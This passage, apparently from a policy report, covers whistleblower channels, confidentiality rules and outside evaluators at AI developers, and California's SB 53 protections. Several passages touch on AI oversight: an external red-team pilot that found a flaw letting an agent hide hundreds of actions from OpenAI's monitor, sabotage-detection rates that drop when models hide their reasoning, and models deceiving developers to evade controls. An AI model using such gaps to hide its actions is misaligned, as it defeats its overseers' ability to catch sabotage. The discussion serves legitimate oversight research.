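A month later the manager, who remembers the tester's question, leaves her out of the next round of testing. He may simply want someone with other skills. To complain, she would have to reveal to him or HR that she had made the report.

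At OpenAI, she could have complained anonymously about retaliation through the Integrity Line. She also could have reported the missing test without first deciding whether it was a breach. But if Compliance had taken the missing test for an honest mistake, its review would have had no deadline, and the launch could have gone ahead before the review was finished.

### What developers have published

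AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including academics and former employees of AI companies. AIWI asks developers to publish their reporting policies, along with figures on how many reports they receive, how they resolve them and what happens to the people who make them. By late January 2026, OpenAI had published a full policy and Anthropic a partial one, but AIWI listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as not having published theirs.

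All three had at least disclosed that they had a policy, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's main page. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of company answers collected by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, xAI said its policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees. xAI again reported a private policy in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that November. Even if only employees can use the channel, other people have reason to read the rules. A researcher considering a job at xAI, for example, might want to know who would investigate a complaint.

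Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company he would not name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. The Information reports that other companies were supportive.

AIWI argues that reporting policies contain no trade secrets and that companies in other industries already publish them. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases. None of the major AI developers did so when AIWI made the comparison. They may worry that outsiders would mistake a rise in reports caused by better training for a rise in wrongdoing. AIWI accepts that a company can publish a good policy and still ignore or punish the people who use it.

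### What insiders know and whether they trust the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers, and reports that a large share did not know about their company's channel or did not understand it. AIWI campaigns on this issue and helps whistleblowers, so it has an interest in finding problems. Its campaign page includes no percentages or explanation of how AIWI recruited the interviewees. Workers who agree to talk to a whistleblower group may also trust their employers less than their colleagues do.

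Individual answers to an anonymous AIWI survey help explain why someone might avoid an internal channel. One insider said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them, rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers automatically learned when someone had taken the training on internal reporting. If that is right, people with something to report had a good reason to skip the training. Beri and Baker favour mandatory training, which would remove this problem because attendance would no longer suggest that someone had a concern to report.

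AIWI and Coventry University have also opened a survey to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft's AI division. AIWI has promised a report but has not yet published the results. Participation is voluntary, and respondents don't have to name their employer. To keep outsiders from distorting the results, AIWI controls access to the survey and includes questions that only an insider could easily answer. It promises not to collect metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but a nervous employee might still decide not to take part.

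Workers may also have heard that reporting internally is more dangerous than going to a regulator. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, involved people who had first reported internally. But that share was likely to be high anyway, because about 75% of the commission's successful whistleblowers in 2021 had also gone to their companies first. An employer also can't easily punish someone for a confidential report to a regulator if it never hears about the report.

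A developer could get better evidence by having an outside firm survey all its staff anonymously. The firm could ask where they would report a skipped test, who would read the report, and what they think would happen to them afterwards. If most staff didn't know where to report a skipped test, a low number of reports would be weak evidence of safety.

The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 may have affected trust more than any policy. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, relay Jasmine Wang's account that an IT error let her open an executive's email by accident and that she reported it within minutes. OpenAI says that she mishandled sensitive information, and neither account is proven. OpenAI's 2026 policy lists improper access to its systems as a form of misconduct, so a worker who reports such an accident may be reporting her own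 misconduct. If Wang's colleagues believe that she lost her job over a mistake she reported, they may not report their own.

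## Setting confidentiality rules and contact with outside evaluators

People who report a danger usually have to reveal information their employer considers confidential, such as a test result, a log file or the existence of an unreleased model. Developers have good reasons to restrict such information, because a rival could use a leaked design to catch up cheaply, and a thief with a copy of a model could run it without its safeguards. In autumn 2026 the authorities arrested someone for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

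The same restrictions can keep a warning from people who could act on it. A contract that forbids sharing any non-public information covers both the plans for a new chip cluster and the fact that a safety test failed. Workers who can't tell which disclosure the company would punish are likely to keep quiet about both.

### Four kinds of information

| Kind | Example | Who may properly receive it |
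|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The design of a new model | Staff who need it; evaluators under contract, if a risk depends on it; authorities, in confidence |
| Security detail | A working method for switching off a monitor | Whoever can fix it; evaluators; other companies with the same flaw; the public only after a fix |
| Safety finding | The monitor missed 40 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage | Everyone who decides on the release; the board; evaluators; regulators; normally the public, at least in summary |
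| Opinion | "We are training models faster than we can test them" | Anyone |

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. US law lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. This exception may not protect a worker who reports the release of a dangerous model, because the release may not violate any law.

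A safety finding can also reveal a trade secret. For example, a company's new design, which is a trade secret, might let a model reason at length without writing its steps down. The company's monitor reads those steps, so with the new design it might catch 60 of 100 planted sabotage attempts instead of 90. A researcher could tell an outside evaluator about the drop alone, but an expert might guess the design from it. Without knowing the design, the evaluator also couldn't judge whether the next model would be worse. Somebody has to decide how much the evaluator may learn, and tell the researcher before the conversation.

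### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI gave departing employees a contract that barred them for life from criticising the company or revealing that the contract existed. OpenAI paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits, and its documents required anyone who left to sign a release within 60 days to keep the units they had already earned. Because OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, staff could normally turn units into cash only at sales the company arranged, and it could also exclude former employees from those sales.

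Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its models improved. He refused to sign the exit agreement, although by his account the units at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal left him free to discuss the terms, which people who had signed could not do. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were satisfied with the company or because a contract barred them from criticizing it.

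Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, that the clause should not have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then published corporate documents from 2023 that contained similar powers, with his signature on them. This doesn't prove he knew, because a chief executive may sign papers without reading every clause. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the promise bound both sides. They still had to protect confidential information.

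If OpenAI really never cancelled anyone's units, that may only mean the threat worked. Nearly everyone who received the contract had a strong financial reason to sign it, and the company had no need to punish people who stayed quiet.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive SEC payments for successful tips. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures (reports that employers cannot legally punish), and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

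The complaint relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can apply the rule to the wording of a document alone. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that warned witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss the investigations without the legal department's approval, although it knew of nobody the form had stopped from contacting the SEC. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held company, over exit agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower payments. OpenAI therefore couldn't have defended itself only by saying that it was private or that it had never carried out its threat.

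But the rule would have given little protection to a researcher worried about a model, because it protects reports to the SEC about securities law. It might cover a claim that OpenAI had misled investors about safety, but it would not cover telling METR or a journalist that a model was dangerous. The SEC doesn't normally comment on its investigations, and the whistleblowers' claims remain allegations.

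### The Right to Warn principles

Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter wanted protection that did not depend on a broken law. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to accept four principles in June 2024:

1. The company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and won't take away earned financial benefits because of such criticism.
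2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let people raise risks with those bodies and the public, as long as they appropriately protect trade secrets.
4. It won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

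Companies have found the fourth principle hardest to accept, because it lets an employee decide that the other processes have failed and then publish confidential information. The signatories limited it by saying that people should not release such information unnecessarily, and by agreeing that workers should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. They did not say who would judge whether a process was adequate. A company can reduce the risk of publication by having a process that workers trust, which is presumably what the signatories intended.

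OpenAI has since dropped its exit terms and opened an anonymous line, so it has met the first principle and part of the second. The third principle does not define appropriate protection of trade secrets, and OpenAI and three of its safety researchers disagreed about what that meant in 2026.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang all worked on keeping models' reasoning readable. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing for preserving this view into how models make decisions. Wang and leaders from four large AI developers were co-authors. Most of the detail about what happened next comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

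| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, drafts a proposal that companies avoid designs with less readable reasoning. Balesni posts it in an internal channel whose members include OpenAI's chief scientist |
| July and August | METR investigates the Hugging Face hack, with Korbak as OpenAI's main technical contact and Greenblatt as a METR contractor |
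| August | Balesni and colleagues write a similar proposal. He discusses it with a board member and a senior executive |
| 1 September | The Information reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that makes it stronger but reveals less of its reasoning |
| Later in September | OpenAI opens a leak inquiry. Its security staff ask the three researchers to unlock their personal phones |
| 1 October | OpenAI dismisses all three, in separate meetings at the same hour |
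| 8 October | They publish a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee |
| 9 October | OpenAI publicly defends the dismissals |

According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators suspected that Greenblatt had leaked to The Information and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats used disappearing messages, which delete themselves after a set time. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders gave this as a reason for dismissing them. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal for this use, but that the app was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and METR has since hired him.

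At least two of them talked to Greenblatt as part of their job. Korbak communicated with him during the METR investigation, on both OpenAI's messaging system and Signal. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the monitoring proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. They also say in their letter that sensitive details were removed, according to the Associated Press. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company.

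Wang says she opened the executive's email by accident and reported it at once. In the Journal's article, carried by Hindustan Times, she also says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access to the inbox, but it had not done so. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the email. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, but did not explain what the problem was.

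OpenAI denies retaliation. In a statement quoted in full by The Indian Express (2026), the company said that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and that it remained forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It told NPR, in an article carried by KJZZ, that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Later in October, it described a "pattern of misconduct", again without details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

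OpenAI has not said publicly which information it believes the researchers mishandled, who received it and when, or which rule they broke. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. It is also unclear whether OpenAI recovered any of the deleted messages or how it treats other employees who use Signal for work.

The known facts fit several explanations. The researchers may have shared something they shouldn't have, they may have misunderstood how far their permission went, or OpenAI may have used a minor breach to remove critics. Balesni himself has suggested a less sinister possibility, that tired and paranoid people ran the investigation badly after a difficult summer. The researchers' prominence as critics is weak evidence of retaliation, because safety researchers who work with outsiders are also the people most likely to be near a real leak. OpenAI's general praise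 for internal debate is weak evidence that it didn't retaliate.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Koch and his co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, point out that the 2026 dismissals came two days after OpenAI signed a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The timing looks bad, but the leak inquiry had begun before the accord.

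Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, though these gave less access than Altman had promised. thezvi reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

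### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator works for an independent organisation but has nearly the same access to a developer's staff and systems as an employee. Most outside testing has instead been done remotely, by sending questions to a model. Evaluators could see how the model answered but not whether anyone at the company was reading its monitoring alerts. Employees know such things, so an embedded evaluator depends on their willingness to talk.

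The terms have varied a great deal, even for the same evaluator within a few months.

| Arrangement in 2026 | Access | What the company can keep out of the public report | What evaluators can say about the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model and its reasoning, remotely | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text | METR disclosed that it needed approval |
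| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face hack | Six days on site | Any non-public information | A description in wording agreed with OpenAI |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July and August | Three weeks with code, documents and staff | Sensitive information | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk team, minus some subjects | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Whether the cuts were justified, without revealing the content |
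| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks with selected models and tests | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the limits affected its conclusions |

METR (2026) disclosed the approval requirement in a note on independence at the start of its June report. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR (2026) negotiated the right to describe the scope and terms of its work, and added a statement on whether it thought OpenAI had removed anything important. In the published version, METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions beyond what the report noted, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Readers can't check such a statement, but it lets the evaluator warn them about important removals without revealing confidential information.

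#### The pilot at OpenAI

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how, from 21 July to 11 August, one METR employee and one Redwood employee tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They read internal code and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building.

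External evaluators found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's AI monitoring system, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI said it had since fixed everything that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

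OpenAI's researchers and security staff received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and unlike in some earlier projects, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. They had agreed to these terms and said they expected more openness in future. The long report was probably more useful to OpenAI's staff, since they could fix what it described. Outsiders who wanted to know how much of the agents' activity went unmonitored had to rely on the summary.

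#### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it is letting evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools.

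Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the company's models. This rule is much clearer for workers than a general warning to protect sensitive information, because it lets them share by default and lists the few exceptions.

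Excluding architecture is the hardest restriction to justify on safety grounds. The three researchers dismissed from OpenAI had been arguing that some new designs make models harder to monitor. If an Anthropic researcher had the same worry, the evidence might concern architecture, the one technical subject METR is not normally allowed to see. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion is that evaluators may also work with its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural information when the need is serious, after internal approval. METR also keeps its embedded team's work separate from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

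The fear of leaks through evaluators has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident, but an evaluator that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks, though it accepts that the comparison isn't exact. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, which experts have criticised, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Both companies had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. METR wanted developers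 to allow private interviews with staff, in which a worker can describe a problem without a manager in the room.

#### OpenAI's November agreements

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will study how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so the directors may learn things about an internal model that the public can't.

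Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. But the agreement requires OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, before Apollo publishes anything based on conversations with staff. If an employee tells Apollo about a skipped test, Apollo can investigate the claim but cannot publish it on the employee's word alone. The restriction guards against rumours. It also means that OpenAI sees the claim before the public does, and may be able to guess who talked.

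#### Proposals for stronger terms

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms that would go further than any of these agreements. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk work. They would also get anything else they asked for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. Assessments would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluator would tell readers whether redactions affected the conclusions.

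They would also require a senior employee to answer for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as a last resort, to a government body. To protect secrets, developers could vet evaluators, supervise them, limit what they take off site and impose a cooling-off period before they work for a rival.

The pilots show that evaluators can find real faults under such arrangements, but they don't yet show that the full proposal would work. They were short and involved very few people. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood couldn't query the model or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Continuous access would also take more staff time, and having a supervisor sit in on every conversation to protect the company's secrets would discourage people from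 speaking freely.

### A rule for staff who talk to evaluators

An evaluator's contract governs the evaluator. Employees need a rule of their own, short enough to remember during a conversation. A developer could start from this outline:

1. **Contacts.** The company lists the evaluator's staff and contractors by name, and the employees assigned to work with them. Any other employee may request a private interview with someone on the list.
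2. **Tools.** The company and the evaluator approve a messaging service that keeps messages for two years. An independent custodian holds the copies, and managers can't browse them. Anyone who uses another app for a work discussion must copy the messages over within one working day.
3. **Excluded subjects.** Employees may discuss anything relevant to the assessment except the subjects on a written list. When someone is unsure, a named person must answer in writing within a day. If the answer is no, the evaluator learns that the company withheld something and roughly what it concerned.
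4. **Mistakes.** If people promptly report an accidental disclosure or improper access, the company fixes the problem first. It doesn't punish them unless they acted deliberately or repeatedly ignored a warning.
5. **Sanctions.** Before imposing one, the company gives the employee written reasons that identify the act, the date and the rule. The employee can reply, and someone outside the management chain decides after checking how the company treated similar cases.
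6. **Authorities.** Nobody needs permission to report to a regulator or the police, or to consult their own lawyer, and nobody has to tell the company about it.

The second clause involves a compromise. Disappearing messages protect a worker whose phone is stolen and an evaluator's source, but they also remove evidence that could clear someone accused of a leak. If the company held copies, workers might avoid the approved service for anything critical. A custodian could hold them instead, and release only messages relevant to a specific allegation, and only to an investigator.

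The list of excluded subjects will need regular review, because a company could gradually add everything embarrassing to it. Charnock and colleagues' requirement to give evaluators a reason for each refusal would make such additions easier to notice. Written reasons for a sanction could contain secrets, so the company might give them to the employee in confidence. The employee could still show them to a lawyer, a regulator or the person reviewing the case.

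Under the outline, the company couldn't treat missing messages as proof that a person had leaked something. Some managers will object that the outline protects leakers, and a deliberate leaker could delete messages and then claim to have made a mistake. But using an unapproved app is still a breach even if nobody can recover the messages, and the company can take a person off evaluator work while it investigates.

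### Applying the rule to the October dismissals

Each side's account would have led to a different result under this rule. OpenAI has given so few details that its column is based on an assumption about what a breach might have been.

| Event | If the researchers are right | If OpenAI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's Signal messages to Greenblatt | Greenblatt is on METR's list and the subject is allowed. Korbak used the wrong app, so he gets a warning and copies the messages over | The messages include an excluded subject. OpenAI identifies them and can dismiss him |
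| Balesni's proposal | He had permission and removed the secrets, so there is nothing to punish | He had permission to talk but included a design detail. The written answer he received shows where the limit was |
| Wang's email access | She reports the accident, and IT closes the access that day | Something beyond opening the message was wrong. OpenAI has to say what, in writing |

Suppose OpenAI had told Balesni that he could discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and he took this to include giving an example of a design the proposal would rule out. OpenAI might see the example as a leak, while Balesni might see it as the whole point of the conversation. Both could sincerely believe that they were following the rules. A written answer from the named person could have settled the question before Balesni sent anything.

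The rule would help OpenAI too, if its account is correct. OpenAI could have pointed the researchers to a message, a date and a rule without publishing any of them. The researchers could still have disputed the decision, but they could not truthfully have said that they received no written reasons.

It would be much less useful against a deliberate pretext. Many employees probably break a rule on messaging apps at some point, and a company that wanted to remove a critic could search for such a breach and punish it severely. Comparing the punishment with those in similar earlier cases would expose this, but there might be no earlier cases if only a few employees are assigned to evaluators.

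OpenAI could also write the rule and then ignore it. Ignoring it would be harder if the company put the rule in its contract with the evaluator and let the evaluator say publicly whether OpenAI had followed it when removing one of the evaluator's contacts. One of the three dismissed researchers had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, but METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals, according to the article KJZZ carried.

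## Legal protection against retaliation

A developer that ignores its own rule on contact with evaluators may face only embarrassment. Workers who lose their jobs need a remedy that a court can enforce. Whistleblower laws give some workers a claim against an employer that retaliates, but these laws cover only some kinds of report and usually help only after the retaliation has happened.

### Five questions for any whistleblower law

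Imagine a tester at an AI developer who writes to a government official about a dangerous model and loses her job a month later. Whether she has a case depends on five questions:

1. **Does the law cover her?** Some laws protect only employees, while others add contractors, former staff or even relatives.
2. **Does it cover what she reported?** Most laws require a suspected breach of the law, and some also accept a danger to the public. She normally needs good grounds for her belief but doesn't have to be right.
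3. **Did she tell someone the law recognises?** Regulators, the police and her own managers usually count. Journalists and outside evaluators usually don't, or count only under strict conditions.
4. **Who has to prove why she lost her job, and how convincingly?** The employer holds most of the evidence, so this often decides the case.
5. **What does she get if she wins?** She might get her job back, lost pay, damages or her legal costs.

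If she falls outside the law, reported the wrong thing or told the wrong person, she loses however strong her evidence of retaliation.

### Dangers that break no law

No general federal statute protects whistleblowers at private companies in the US, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research organisation LawAI. Congress has protected workers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing. States have their own laws, but most cover only reports of illegal conduct.

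Lawmakers have some reason for that limit. Courts can decide whether an employer may have broken a law, but they are poorly suited to judging every disagreement about a product. Without the limit, an employee might claim protection merely for having lost an argument about a launch.

Few laws govern what an AI model may be able to do. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its tests show that users can coax it into very effective help with a biological weapon. If no law forbids the release, a whistleblower law that covers only reports of illegal conduct does not protect an employee who warns the government. The employee may also not know whether the release is illegal. A biologist, for example, can recognise a dangerous answer but would need a lawyer to find out whether the law protects reporting it.

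The "Right to Warn" signatories made the same complaint in 2024. Groups supporting a federal bill repeated it in a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, writing that whistleblowers' past disclosures were "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal".

US law already has another test, which protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have applied it for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The danger must be specific, so general unease doesn't qualify. A researcher who wrote that AI was advancing too fast would probably fail the test, but would have a much better chance after reporting that a model due for release on Thursday gave usable weapon instructions in 3 of 10 attempts.

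A broader test also carries risks. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. A public warning could also show attackers what a model can do. Both risks are good reasons to control who receives a report, but they don't justify denying protection to reports of dangers that break no law, since an official can receive those reports in confidence.

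### California's two laws

Most people who build frontier models in the United States work in California, so its laws matter most. The state's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer broke a law or regulation and report it to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. It applies to almost every employer in the state and also protects employees who refuse to do something illegal (Smith, 2026).

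Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code does not cover independent contractors or reports of dangers that break no law. A supplier probably can't punish a rater it employs for making a protected report. It is less clear that the section would stop the developer from asking the supplier to replace the rater.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It imposes extra duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

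SB 53 indirectly widened the protection in section 1102.5 by making more conduct illegal. A large developer now has to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Section 1102.5 therefore protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of these duties, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. For example, it protects an engineer who reports a manager for skipping a test that the framework requires. If the company first removes the test from the framework and publishes its reason, the engineer may have nothing illegal to report.

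#### Reports of catastrophic danger

SB 53 also created section 1107.1, which protects some reports even when no law has been broken. It covers only a "covered employee", meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents are:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes death, injury or damage to property
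- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke it

LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety probably qualify. The definition could be read broadly to include everyone in information security, because they help prevent theft of the weights, or narrowly to include only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks. An engineer who builds the product's subscription page is unlikely to qualify under either reading.

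The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

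Many serious dangers fall outside this definition. A danger expected to cause 49 casualties is below the threshold, and few researchers could estimate a number so precisely. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in hundreds of separate conversations, the harm wouldn't count because there would be no single incident. A large cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help doesn't count, however much damage it does. LawAI worries that potential whistleblowers will keep quiet because they can't tell whether a danger is big enough to qualify.

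Covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Outside evaluators are not on the list. If OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak for what he told METR's contractor, as he believes, Section 1107.1 would not protect those messages, even if they concerned a catastrophic risk. Mikita Balesni's talks with a board member and a senior executive fit the list better, but he would still have to connect less readable reasoning in models to a specific catastrophic danger.

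#### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to make anonymous, good-faith reports within the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The section's text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, requires the company to update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and the company's response. The company must also share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not see that report.

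These duties fill a gap in OpenAI's policy, which sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern, but they are still slow compared with a release schedule. A tester who reports a missing test eight days before a launch could receive her first update three weeks after the launch, and the board might learn of her report even later.

She could also use the channel properly and have no protection. She needs only good faith to file a report, but section 1107.1 forbids retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. LawAI's analysis suggests that she would have no claim under the section if she honestly misread a test log that a careful colleague would have understood, and her manager then identified her and retaliated.

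Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either by displaying a notice at work and sending an equivalent to remote staff, or by getting a written acknowledgement from each person every year. They may not use contracts to prevent protected disclosures.

#### Proof and remedies

An employee who sues must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard). The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report.

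A court can order the developer to pay a successful employee's legal fees. It can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, for example to stop a dismissal from taking effect. This is the only remedy that might keep a researcher working on a model while there is still time to address their concerns. When deciding whether to issue the order, the court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. The employer can't suspend the order by appealing, but it can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

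Fines for violating the whistleblower rules are small. LawAI reports a maximum of $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A company with $500 million a year in revenue takes in $10,000 in about ten and a half minutes. Damages in a private lawsuit could be much larger, but the worker has to bring the case.

### The argument over narrow coverage

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argued that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An earlier draft, which LawAI analysed before the act passed, would have protected contractors as well as employees, but the final act does not protect contractors. The final act did, however, let covered employees report smaller dangers by halving the draft's threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

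Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* supported the secure channel and the workplace notices but criticized the limits on which developers, employees and types of harm the law covers. It warned that these limits could discourage employees with reasonable concerns from reporting them.

LawAI also makes the best argument for narrow coverage, that people responsible for critical safety incidents are likely to understand the risks and make better-informed reports. An official with few technical staff could waste weeks on a rumour about a test from someone who had never seen it. A modest law was also easier to pass. LawAI said the draft was written to minimise controversy, and some prominent opponents of an earlier California AI bill approved of this one.

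The act already requires reasonable cause, which weakens the argument that limiting protection by job title keeps reports well informed. A product engineer with only a rumour would fail that test even without the limit, but the limit excludes even an engineer who had read the logs and might pass it. The argument also doesn't explain why the act excludes contracted red-teamers, who may have found the danger themselves. A legislature worried about trade secrets could have protected contractors only when they reported to the attorney general.

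LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. A researcher could therefore make a protected report to an official who could not act on it.

### SB 53's first year

There are no official figures yet on how many people have used the new protection. SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year from 2027. Courts do not appear to have decided who counts as a covered employee.

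The clearest change in the first year was in companies' written policies. Anthropic published its reporting rules two weeks before the act took effect, and OpenAI replaced its policy less than two weeks afterwards. The timing suggests that the law helped prompt these changes, although AIWI's campaign for publication may also have contributed.

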